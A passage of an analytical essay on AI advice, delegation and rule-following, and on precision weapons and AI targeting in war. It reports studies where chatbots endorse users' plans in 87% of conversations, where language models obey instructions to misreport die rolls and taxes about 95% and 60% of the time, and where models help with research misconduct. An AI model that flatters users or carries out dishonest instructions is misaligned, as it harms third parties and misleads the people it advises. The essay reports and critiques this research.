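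A more likely problem with current chatbots is that they agree with whatever the user already wants to do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The chatbot endorsed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. The model gave everything to charity all 20 times the researchers asked it to divide the money itself, but the donations it suggested to users averaged only about £37.

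Users planned to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance. The experiment does show that a model's own answer to an ethical question doesn't reliably predict the advice it will give. No rule requires anyone to give to charity, so the experiment doesn't show how an agreeable chatbot would affect someone already inclined to break a rule.

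### Delegating the report

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants report ten die rolls for one to six cents each. The rolls appeared on a screen, so the researchers could tell exactly who cheated. People tend to be more honest when their cheating can be detected. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program report them, which they instructed in one of three ways.

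- Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3". About 75% of them asked for honest reports.
- Some chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. About 50% chose the honest set.
- Some set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 15% chose full accuracy.

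Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. In a second experiment, 801 other people could choose whether to delegate, and the honesty rates among those who did were nearly the same. No independent team appears to have repeated the dial experiment yet.

The researchers then let people instruct the delegate in their own words, which allowed a comparison of human and machine delegates. In the die-roll task, people did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a second task, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

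Human and machine delegates differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human delegates complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing lost them money. Four language models released in 2023 and 2024 complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. About 14 of every 100 people asked the machine for full cheating in the die-roll task. At these rates, human delegates would carry out four to six of those requests and the models about 13. Delegating to a machine can therefore increase cheating even if people don't ask for more of it. Rahwan also told Scientific American that the models behaved more dishonestly than humans when told to cheat only partially.

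Warnings to the models helped, and the most effective was an outright ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the four models. A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add the ban, so a company would have to insert it automatically and write a new one for each task.

Newer models often refuse open requests to break rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examined requests for help in getting around rules, most of which were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Models gave usable help in about 25% of the cases involving these flawed rules, and in only 4% of cases where the rule deserved to be followed. They are less reliable in some professional settings. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found that models sometimes helped with requests that they could recognise as breaches of research integrity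 when asked directly. They refused more often when told to consider research norms first. Neither result shows what a model will do when a user asks for the highest possible profit without mentioning cheating.

### Whether vague instructions explain the cheating

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more through a machine when they can profit without having to ask for a lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has put the lie into words, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the program chose how to make the profit. As the researchers had predicted, the dial and the example sets produced more cheating than self-reporting and written rules.

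The experiments support this account only in part. A quarter of participants cheated by writing explicit rules, which surprised the researchers and can't be explained by vagueness. Free text let people be as vague as they liked, but by their own account only about 25% of their instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same as with written rules. Outside raters put the figure at 40%. The opportunity to be vague was evidently not enough. The dial's ready-made profit option may also have mattered, since participants could have taken it as permission.

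The scoring may exaggerate the dial's effect, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. If participants had chosen positions at random, about 14% would have been classed as honest, close to the 15% the researchers observed. The pattern also held when they analysed the amounts claimed, but random settings would have raised those too. Few people are likely to have chosen entirely at random, but some may have settled for a middle position without thinking of it as cheating. The researchers asked about guilt and other feelings and found no clear pattern, so they have no direct evidence that the dial made people feel less guilty.

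Another experiment suggests that some people do use AI to share responsibility. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. The comparison is not randomised, because participants chose whether to involve the AI. But people with a generous disposition were more likely to involve it, so the lower giving is not simply due to selfish people choosing the AI. Those who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it. In the die-roll experiment with optional delegation, by contrast, about half of participants delegated regardless of which method they were offered, so they did not seek out the one that made cheating easiest.

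Giving an AI a vague goal could protect someone's reputation in a way that an explicit instruction would not. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person who set a harmless goal and an AI that used illegal means to reach it. They blamed the AI more than the person. But when the person and the AI made the same decision, participants preferred to blame the person.

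Blaming an adviser may be less effective. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) tested whether people are more lenient towards someone who acted selfishly after reading advice. According to Maier and colleagues, whether the advice came from a person or an AI affected how responsible the decision-maker seemed, but not how much others paid to punish them.

Shifting responsibility can also lead people to follow a rule more often, as it may have done with Kentucky's bail judges. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that groups facing a shared loss cooperated more when their members let artificial agents act for them. These effects depend on what the software recommends or does, and on whether people already wanted to follow the rule.

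### Professionals who face penalties

Participants in the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues could gain no more than 60 cents by cheating and faced no penalty. An accountant who falsifies a report may gain far more but can also lose a career, so it is hard to say whether professionals would cheat more or less. The tax experiment partly addresses this limitation because cheating took money from a charity that most participants supported, but the participants were still anonymous.

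Kipp, Curtis and Li (2020), in *The Attenuating Effect of Intelligent Agents and Agent Autonomy*, used a setting closer to professional life. They asked 146 people with management experience to imagine running a division that was about to miss its profit target. The participants could raise the division's reported profit by lowering their estimates of future expenses, and an assistant would then look for evidence to support the new figures. If the auditor rejected the estimates, the person responsible could be fired.

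Participants lowered the estimates by an average of about $69,000 when the assistant was human and $33,000 when it was software. This is weak evidence that software makes managers more honest, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The study had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether either kind makes managers more or less honest than working alone.

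The assistant's predictability made about as much difference as whether it was human, though both differences could be due to chance. Participants lowered the estimates by about $69,000 when the assistant sometimes departed from instructions and by $32,000 when it followed them predictably. This fits the idea that people bend rules more when they have less control over the work. But participants' answers linked loss of control to shifted responsibility only when the assistant was human. The penalty was also hypothetical, since everyone received a flat $3 whatever they decided.

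Real managers may still care about sharing responsibility. *Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch) studied why managers take advice from people and software, and concluded that they want to share responsibility more than they want an accurate decision. A manager with that motive has little reason to check whether the advice is right.

Protte and Mir Djawadi added a penalty to the die-roll task. Participants could lose a substantial sum if a person or a machine checked their report and found it false. When participants knew how the check worked, they cheated about as much with either checker. When the process was unclear, they cheated more with the machine, and tended to report either the true number or the highest possible one. Because the machine only checked reports, the result doesn't show how penalties would affect people who take advice from AI or delegate to it. But it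 does suggest that employers who use software to check reports should explain how the checks work.

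## Precision weapons and civilian casualties

Guided bombs and missiles have the longest record of any technology expected to help armed forces follow the laws of war. Their record is only a rough guide to the effects of decision support, because a bomb can't remind a commander of a rule or recommend the wrong target. But guided weapons, like some AI tools, make an action easier to carry out, and a commander may then do it more carefully, more often, or both. Most of the evidence is civilian death counts, and a civilian death is not by itself a violation.

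### What the law requires

Three rules of international humanitarian law govern most attacks. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects. Precautions require the attacker to do whatever is feasible to verify the target and to consider weapons and tactics that would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

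Just Security explains that proportionality depends on what the attacker knew, and should have known, before the attack. A commander who bombed a house without checking whether anyone was inside may have broken the duty to take precautions, even if the house was empty.

Conversely, an army can obey the law and still kill many civilians. Eggert (2022) points out in *Handle With Care* that the law permits unintended civilian deaths that are proportionate to a military aim, even when the war itself is unjust.

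Accurate weapons mainly help attackers follow the rules on precautions and proportionality, because they can destroy the same target with less expected harm. They can also make the law more demanding. Barela and Plaw (2016), in *The Precision of Drones*, note that states must use the least harmful means available to achieve a legitimate military purpose. A strike that was lawful when a force had only unguided bombs may therefore be unlawful once it can spare guided ones.

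### Strikes multiplied by harm per strike

A force that kills fewer civilians per strike can still kill more in total if it strikes more often. The same is true of violations. Suppose 4 of every 100 strikes break the law, and a new weapon reduces this to 2. If the force also goes from 100 strikes to 300, its compliance rate rises from 96% to 98%, but it commits 6 violations instead of 4.

Barela and Plaw's figures show that civilian deaths do not always rise and fall with the number of strikes. They averaged three independent databases of US strikes, mostly by drones, in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Strikes rose from 55 in 2009 to 117 in 2010, but the minimum number of civilian deaths per strike fell from 1.7 to 0.36, so the minimum total fell from 94 to 42. In Afghanistan, international forces cut their airstrikes from 1,136 in 2014 to 411 in 2015, but civilian deaths hardly changed, from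 104 to 103. One attack by a manned gunship on a hospital in Kunduz killed 42 of the 103.

### The case for precision

Bombing has become far more accurate since the Second World War, when half of the bombs from an American B-17 landed within about 3,300 feet of the aim point, according to *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013). To be fairly sure of destroying one small target, the air force would have needed about 9,000 bombs from 1,500 aircraft. With the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a $22,000 guidance kit that fits onto an ordinary bomb, half of the bombs land less than 20 feet from the aim point, in an area at least 27,000 times smaller.

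American forces used guided weapons in 8.8% of attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, 65% in the first phase of the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and 68% in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. When a bomb lands where the crew aimed it, people a few streets away are much safer, and the crew needs fewer bombs. This has very likely saved civilians in strikes that would have happened anyway.

Casualty figures are harder to interpret. *Playing a blinder*, from Geographical Imaginations, quotes the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British organisation that has tracked American drone strikes. By the Bureau's count, strikes in Pakistan killed an average of more than three civilians each under President George W. Bush and fewer than one under President Barack Obama. Drones carried guided missiles under both presidents, so the introduction of guidance can't explain the drop.

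Markham and Schmitt distinguish accuracy, which means hitting the aim point, from precision, which also requires choosing the right aim point. In Afghanistan, American aircraft twice bombed warehouses belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the weapons landed exactly where the crews had aimed them. Accuracy does not help an attacker comply with the principle of distinction if the attacker has mistaken a civilian target for a military one.

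### Counting civilian deaths

In June 2011 Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said that American drones had not caused "a single collateral death" in a year. Lawfare reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism put civilian deaths at 84 to 193 in 2010 and 52 to 146 in 2011.

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, gives several reasons why official counts could be too low without anyone lying. Fighters live among civilians and dress like them. A crew that mistakes a farmer for a fighter will usually record a dead fighter. Aerial cameras can't show who is under a collapsed roof. The government also classed fewer of the dead as civilians than it would have under international law.

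The American military depends heavily on outsiders to find its errors. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) found in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* that outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. They also found that officials often rejected reports without asking outside sources for enough information, and in practice required stronger evidence than they said they required.

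Independent counts rely largely on news reports, but the Pakistani region where most of the strikes took place was closed to outside reporters. Local sources may exaggerate or conceal civilian deaths. The Columbia Human Rights Clinic reviewed the three main databases and warned that they too may miss many deaths.

Barela and Plaw found that official death counts for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were between a quarter and a half of the independent counts, while the official count for Iraq and Syria was about one thirty-fourth of the independent one. If officials had missed the same share of deaths everywhere, the ratios between campaigns would still be right. Because the share varied, the air war in Iraq and Syria looks much safer in comparisons based on official figures than in those based on independent figures.

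Even a complete count of civilian deaths would leave out other harm, such as displacement. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes research that used mobile phone data from Yemen and found that many people left their homes after American drone strikes, including strikes that killed no civilians. In a 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, governments agreed to collect data on such indirect effects as well as on deaths and injuries. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis report in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* that 88 states had endorsed the declaration by October 2025.

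### Drones and manned aircraft

In his CNA analysis, Larry Lewis found that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as engagements by manned aircraft. This was true even though a drone crew can watch a target for hours without danger to itself, which should make it easier to notice civilians. Lewis used classified military records, and only a summary is public.

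According to the same summary, which Geographical Imaginations reproduces, drones caused about the same number of civilian casualties "per incident" as manned aircraft, which seems to contradict the previous finding. Lewis later explained that an engagement is any use of force against a target, while an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. Both findings can therefore be true.

| | Manned aircraft | Drones |
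|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 1,000 | 60 |
| Incidents (engagements that harm civilians) | 10 | 6 |
| Civilian casualties | 30 | 18 |
| Casualties per incident | 3 | 3 |
| Share of engagements that harm civilians | 1% | 10% |

In this example, a strike that goes wrong does the same damage whether a drone or a manned aircraft carried it out, but drone strikes go wrong ten times as often. Manned aircraft still harm more civilians in total because they attack far more often. In reality, drones accounted for only 5% to 6% of the weapons aircraft released in Afghanistan during the period.

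Lewis attributed the difference partly to drone crews' and analysts' lack of training in how to avoid harming civilians. If so, the tenfold gap reflects how the US used drones at the time and may not apply to other wars. Outsiders also can't tell whether the study compared similar missions. A pilot defending soldiers under fire and a drone crew tracking a suspect through a village face different risks of error. Drones also supplied the video for many attacks by manned aircraft, so the two kinds of strike were not fully separate.

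In *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, published in 2016 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Zenko and Wolf gave an even larger estimate. They concluded that a drone strike was roughly thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as an airstrike by a manned aircraft. For drones, they averaged three independent databases for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. For manned aircraft, they used air force data on attacks in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. They used the United Nations' count of deaths in Afghanistan, and averaged counts from the Pentagon and Airwars, a monitoring group, for Iraq and Syria.

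Barela and Plaw show that this method exaggerated the gap. Zenko and Wolf counted strikes for drones but individual bombs and missiles for manned aircraft. In Iraq and Syria there were about 3.4 bombs or missiles per strike, so this alone made manned aircraft there look more than three times as safe as they would have if counted by strike. Zenko and Wolf also averaged the Airwars count of 1,118 deaths with the Pentagon's 35, which cut the total almost in half, but they made no such reduction for drones. And they compared drone strikes since 2009 with a campaign in Iraq and Syria that began in August 2014, by which time drone strikes had become much less deadly.

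The ratio changes greatly with the counts and the period. In the table, the middle row is calculated from Barela and Plaw's yearly figures.

| Source of the counts | Deaths per strike, mostly drones (Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia) | Deaths per strike, mostly manned (Iraq, Syria) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official counts, 2009–15 against 2014–16 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Independent minimum counts, 2009–15 against 2014–16 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 5 |
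| Independent minimum counts, 2014–16 for both | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.7 |

The first row comes from *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes in Pakistan, Yemen*, in which Zenko repeated the comparison later in 2016, using only government data and counting strikes on both sides of the comparison. Zenko himself called the official death toll for Iraq and Syria "simply unbelievable".

The last row is the fairest comparison, but it rests on about nine civilian deaths in 130 drone strikes, which is too few to show that drones are safer. Four more deaths would have erased the difference. The missions also differed. In Iraq and Syria, aircraft often attacked fighters holding territory along a front, while most targets in Pakistan and Yemen lived among civilians. Nobody has shown that either kind of aircraft kills fewer civilians when both carry out the same task.

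### Tighter rules in Pakistan

Armed forces turn the law's broad standards into rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force and are usually stricter than the law. American forces also use a standard procedure for estimating collateral damage, which Just Security describes. Staff check whether any civilians are within range of the blast. If there are, staff look for ways to protect them, such as delaying the fuse so that the bomb explodes inside the building, or attacking from another direction. If some civilians are still at risk, staff estimate how many the strike may kill or injure.

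The estimate of civilian harm determines how senior the officer approving a strike must be. A strike expected to kill two civilians might need a general's approval. This step is decision support, and works somewhat like the Philadelphia hard stop, which sent doctors to a pharmacist. But the estimate covers only harm to bystanders, so if the supposed fighter is a farmer, it is wrong because it doesn't count him as a civilian.

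In May 2013 Obama announced that the US would carry out counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones only with "near certainty" that they would not kill or injure civilians. The previous standard was "reasonable certainty". Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) tested in *Double Standards* whether the stricter standard saved lives in Pakistan. Officials told them that the government had begun to apply it well before the speech, so the researchers looked for a sudden drop in deaths in July 2011.

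Before that month, the US carried out an average of 5.2 strikes a month in Pakistan, and each killed an average of 2.3 civilians. Afterwards, it carried out 3.2 strikes a month, and each killed an average of 0.5 civilians. Civilian deaths fell from 11.9 to 1.7 a month. If only the number of strikes had changed, they would have fallen to about 7.3 a month, so most of the drop came from each strike killing fewer civilians.

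To separate the effect of the new standard from gradual trends, Raman and colleagues compared the months just before and just after the change. They estimate that the standard prevented about 12 deaths a month, or two per strike. This evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. In their most cautious calculation, a drop this large in monthly deaths would arise by chance about 7% of the time, or about 14% when they used a longer period. They found no sudden drop when they analysed strikes one by one.

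The choice of date is also a problem. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly because a statistical search had found a break in the casualty data around then. Such a search picks a date when deaths fell sharply, so a test at that date is likely to find a fall whatever caused it.

The yearly figures also suggest that much of the improvement came earlier. In Barela and Plaw's data, deaths per strike fell most between 2009 and 2010, then rose again in 2011. A cruise missile attack in Yemen that killed as many as 41 civilians may have inflated the 2009 figure, but without those deaths it would still be about 1.0 per strike, compared with 0.36 in 2010. Barela and Plaw also report that the 2013 policy never formally applied to parts of Pakistan.

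War on the Rocks describes other changes during these years, including better drones, more intelligence analysts and more training for crews. The most dangerous militants may also have been dead by then, which would have left the US with less urgent targets and more time to wait for a clear shot. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely because the number of strikes did not drop suddenly in July 2011. Their estimate that the standard saved 320 lives assumes that later strikes would otherwise have been as deadly as earlier ones, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed.

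The stricter standard probably helped, since it required better identification of targets and more checks before approval, but how much of the improvement it caused is unknown. Civilian deaths became rare after Obama's speech. Bennett-Jones cites Bureau of Investigative Journalism counts of 416 to 953 civilians killed in the 371 strikes in Pakistan before the speech, and 0 to 6 in the 42 strikes after it.

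### Tighter rules in Afghanistan

The near-certainty standard did not cover Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria, which the government considered active war zones, but commanders in Afghanistan had tightened their own rules several times. Geographical Imaginations relates Lewis's account of the early attempts. Between 2006 and 2009, the military investigated each incident that harmed civilians, changed its guidance and promised that it would not happen again, but similar incidents kept happening. Lewis credits an independent study with breaking this cycle by examining several years of incidents together and identifying what they had in common.

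In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces, ordered leaders to limit airstrikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. He also introduced an award for "courageous restraint". Raman and colleagues cite research by Felter and Shapiro and conclude that the restraint initiative saved civilians but led to more American casualties, and soon failed for that reason. Soldiers who can't call in an airstrike may have to fight their way out, so strict rules of engagement can also cause harm, as hard stops do in hospitals.

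Seven months after McChrystal's order, a drone crew in Uruzgan province watched three vehicles that they took for an enemy convoy. A military lawyer who knew the rules of engagement and the order joined them late in the operation. Commanders were preparing to have helicopters stop the vehicles and find out who was inside, but two attack helicopters fired on the vehicles first and killed between 15 and 21 civilians. Knowing the rules did not help because the people involved were wrong about who was in the vehicles.

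CNA found that the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan were more likely to cause civilian casualties than the military's drone strikes in Afghanistan. This fits the idea that procedures matter more than the aircraft, though CNA warns that the two campaigns differed in important ways.

### The air war in Yemen

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out more than 25,000 air raids on Yemen between 2015 and 2022. Bales and Mutschler, in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, cite Yemen Data Project figures showing that over a third of the raids hit civilian sites, such as farms, markets, hospitals and water systems. The targets of another 39% are unknown. Civilian sites therefore made up more than half of the known targets.

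Bales and Mutschler argue that the two countries meant to make life unbearable in areas controlled by the Houthis, the armed movement they were fighting. They suggest that destroying scattered wells and farms with unguided bombs would have wasted aircraft and ammunition, but that guided weapons made it practical. If they are right, the weapons' accuracy helped the attackers break the rule of distinction.

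The data alone don't prove this, because a school or farm can become a lawful target if fighters use it, and a list of what bombs hit does not show what the attackers intended. But inaccurate weapons and isolated mistakes are unlikely to explain so many raids on civilian sites over seven years.

Saudi and Emirati aircraft also took part in the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Syria, under American targeting rules and operational control. According to Bales and Mutschler, they kept more closely to military targets there than in Yemen. The enemy and the aims were different, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules, but it suggests that the air forces were capable of more restraint than they showed in Yemen. Outside pressure also seems to have mattered. Attacks on civilian targets in Yemen declined for a time after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi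 drew attention to the war, and rose again when UN monitoring weakened.

Bales and Mutschler conclude that restraint comes from political systems rather than accurate weapons, because democratic leaders have to answer to voters, courts and the press. They concede that Israel, a democracy, has caused immense civilian harm in Gaza with precision weapons, and suggest that weaker checks on its government may be part of the reason. That may be true, but the theory can't be proved wrong if every harsh campaign by a democracy counts as a sign of democratic decline.

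### The precision paradox

Fox, a retired US Army officer, argues that accurate weapons often increase civilian casualties, which he calls the "precision paradox". When a strike hits its aim point but fails to achieve its purpose, the attacker strikes again or sends in ground troops, and each further attack harms more civilians. In March and April 2003, the US tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders with precision strikes. The strikes killed none of them, and more than 100 bystanders died.

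*Are Smart Bombs Actually Killing More Civilians?*, published in The National Interest, uses a hypothetical example to show how guided weapons could kill more civilians than unguided ones. If each guided strike kills one civilian and the attacker needs five strikes to succeed, five civilians die. Fewer would die if a single unguided strike succeeded and killed two.

The example works only if the less accurate weapon succeeds the first time. One of the failed strikes in 2003 hit a farm where Saddam Hussein was not present, so an unguided bomb would not have killed him either. When strikes fail because of bad intelligence, an attacker with unguided weapons has to repeat them just as often and will usually need more bombs each time.

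Fox concedes that quantitative analysis cannot support the theory, because nobody can refight a battle with different weapons. Fox's main examples are the battles to retake Raqqa and Mosul from Islamic State, which lasted about five and ten months and caused great destruction. But Islamic State fought from inside the cities and, in Raqqa, used residents as human shields, so casualties would probably have been high with any weapons. The theory also applies only to strikes that fail the first time, and Fox does not measure how often this happens. Fox accepts that the case that precision spares civilians is stronger in counterterrorism than in conventional war.

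The paradox is more convincing for strikes that would not have happened with less accurate weapons. Markham and Schmitt note that air forces usually need advanced precision weapons to attack insurgents who live among civilians. Without such weapons, a military might launch a ground raid instead, or not attack at all and so kill no civilians. Raman and colleagues report that the Obama administration approved drone strikes outside declared war zones at ten times the rate of its predecessor. Obama later said that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

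This is evidence that leaders can become more willing to attack when their own forces face little risk and they have confidence in the weapon. It does not show how much of the increase came from accuracy, because the drone fleet grew and the war in neighbouring Afghanistan intensified in the same years. To find out whether precision has saved civilians overall, researchers would have to estimate how many of the strikes would have gone ahead without it.

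## AI support in choosing military targets

A guided missile will destroy whatever is at the coordinates it receives, so compliance with the rule of distinction depends mostly on how targets are chosen. Armed forces now also use AI to help choose them. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support tool made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single battlefield picture, and proposes ways to attack.

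### From a database entry to a strike

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the damage. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains which legal duties apply during targeting. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describe what Maven does. For a building chosen in advance, the process can be summarized in five steps.

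| Step | What people do | Where AI output can enter | Main legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Analysts propose a target, usually from a database built up over years | Suggested targets, with coordinates and a priority ranking | Attack only military objectives |
| Verification | Analysts check that the building is still what the database describes | Comparison of old and new satellite images | Do everything feasible to verify the target |
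| Estimate of civilian harm | Staff work out who is in range and choose a weapon and a time | Suggested munitions | Take precautions, and expect no excessive harm |
| Legal review | A military lawyer checks that the target and the plan are lawful | Summaries of documents by a language model | All of the above |
| Approval | A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, decides | The ranked list and the plan | All of the above, with constant care to spare civilians |

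The later of these five checks mostly rely on the earlier ones. If the database describes a school as a naval depot, staff will expect few civilian deaths, and the lawyer will find the attack proportionate. Just Security points out that a legal review of such a file would not have revealed the basic error.

Suppose four people check a target and each misses half of the mistakes. If each uses separate evidence, about 6% of mistakes get past all four. If all four read the same database entry, a mistake in that entry may get past them every time. AI can therefore help by adding new evidence, but it adds little if it only reads the same entry faster.

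### The case that AI can improve compliance

Larry Lewis, who compared drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan, has also studied how civilian harm happens more generally. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) argue that the debate about military AI has concentrated on the duty not to attack civilians and neglected the duty to take precautions. They searched several thousand real incidents for recurring failures that existing techniques might catch, and suggest starting with four.

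- Someone walks into the target area while the crew concentrates on the target. Software could watch the surroundings and raise an alert.
- The scene has changed since staff estimated the civilian harm, for example because more cars are parked outside. Software could compare the images.
- A crew tracking a vehicle loses it and picks up a civilian one by mistake. Software could recognise that it is a different vehicle.
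- A crew overlooks a red cross or red crescent. Software could recognise the symbol, and the Australian military has tested this in field experiments.

All of these tools would alert people who accept the rule but have missed a fact, the kind of help that works best in medicine. Lewis and Ilachinski also examined a mistaken drone strike in Kabul and concluded that such tools could possibly have prevented it. But they present their work as a first step that identifies where AI might help. They did not measure how often its alerts would be right or whether crews would act on them.

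False alerts would be common but might not matter much. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites, and software flags 9 of them along with 5% of the rest. Analysts would then have about 59 flagged targets to examine, and only 15% of the flags would be correct (the positive predictive value). A doctor might stop reading drug alerts that were wrong that often, but checking 59 targets is far less work than checking 1,000. A false alert also takes up only some of an analyst's time, while missing a school can lead to a hundred deaths.

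Lewis and Ilachinski are less confident that armed forces will build such tools. They see no military choosing equipment because it protects civilians, and note that forces acquired guided weapons to hit military targets more effectively.

Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, argues that states already have a legal duty to make systematic efforts to improve their technology, including AI, as well as their training and procedures. An officer planning an attack only has to take feasible precautions. If the only available video is blurred because of poor supply management, the officer can obey the law and still kill civilians whom a sharper picture would have revealed. Margulies thinks the state's duty is wider because the law requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and care is not constant if it begins only when an officer starts planning a strike.

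Without this argument, a badly equipped officer and a negligent ministry could each escape responsibility. But Margulies accepts that the duty requires only good faith, a relaxed standard, and that its demands depend on a state's resources. It would be hard to show that a government had breached the duty by failing to buy a particular program.

A narrower argument starts from the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If software can compare a target with recent images in seconds, that comparison becomes feasible, and a force that has the software but doesn't use it may be breaking the law. AI could then make the rule more demanding, as guided weapons did.

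### The case that AI weakens the checks

Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. One of its main concerns is speed. British forces tested a digital targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it cut the time from finding a target to attacking it from hours or days to minutes. The law takes account of how much time an attacker has, so a force could speed up its own operations and then claim it had no time to check. Human Rights Watch argues that a force may not use time pressure it created as an excuse.

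Another objection is that officers must judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive from the circumstances of each attack, but software turns those circumstances into scores and probabilities. If the data behind a score are incomplete or wrong, the officer may have no way to notice. Human Rights Watch describes such an officer as applying the law to a representation of the situation that nobody in the room can test. Automation bias makes this problem worse, though the West Point cadets who took Horowitz and Kahn's test were less prone to it than civilians.

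Human Rights Watch also argues that armed forces are introducing these systems faster than anyone can test them. Engineers can only partly predict how a machine-learning system will behave, and results from one war may not apply in another.

The legal argument about speed is strong, but the effect of faster software on checking depends on how commanders use the time it saves. If preparing a target takes one hour instead of ten, the staff can spend the other nine on verification or prepare nine more targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, said during the war with Iran that AI could turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". By 11 March 2026, the twelfth day of the war, American forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. That pace suggests a preference for more targets, but it doesn't show how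 many the US would have hit without AI.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israel has used in Gaza, some of which use AI, and concludes that they rely on faulty data and rough approximations. The two best known are Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which helps identify people as suspected fighters. Israel has publicly acknowledged using Gospel to produce targets quickly. Accounts differ on what Lavender does and how officers used it.

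The most detailed account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972 in 2024. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter early in the war.

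The Israeli army denies that it uses AI to identify fighters. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts examine each target independently, and that staff assess the expected civilian harm case by case.

If the officers are right, human approval was little more than a formality. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and checking that a target is male does not establish whether he is a civilian. A fixed allowance of civilian deaths would also replace the case-by-case judgement that proportionality requires, because the military value of killing a junior fighter varies. If the army is right, its analysts may have removed many of the errors before any strike. The records of those reviews could show who is right, but Israel has not published them. A 10% error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how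 often analysts misidentified people when they worked without the system.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Teachers had called parents to collect their children after hearing of bombing in Tehran, and some families were still waiting. Just Security reports that three missiles struck the compound. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026).

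Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to 182. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at 157 to 168. The Washington Post quoted Iranian state media as reporting at least 175 deaths. In a July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites the same media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died. Part of the difference may be due to confusion, since the Associated Press gives 168 as the state media's figure for all the dead.

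The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that it had its own entrances and, by 2017, a play area. The school also had an online presence for years. But the target database of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly took the coordinates for the strike from that entry without checking it against current images.

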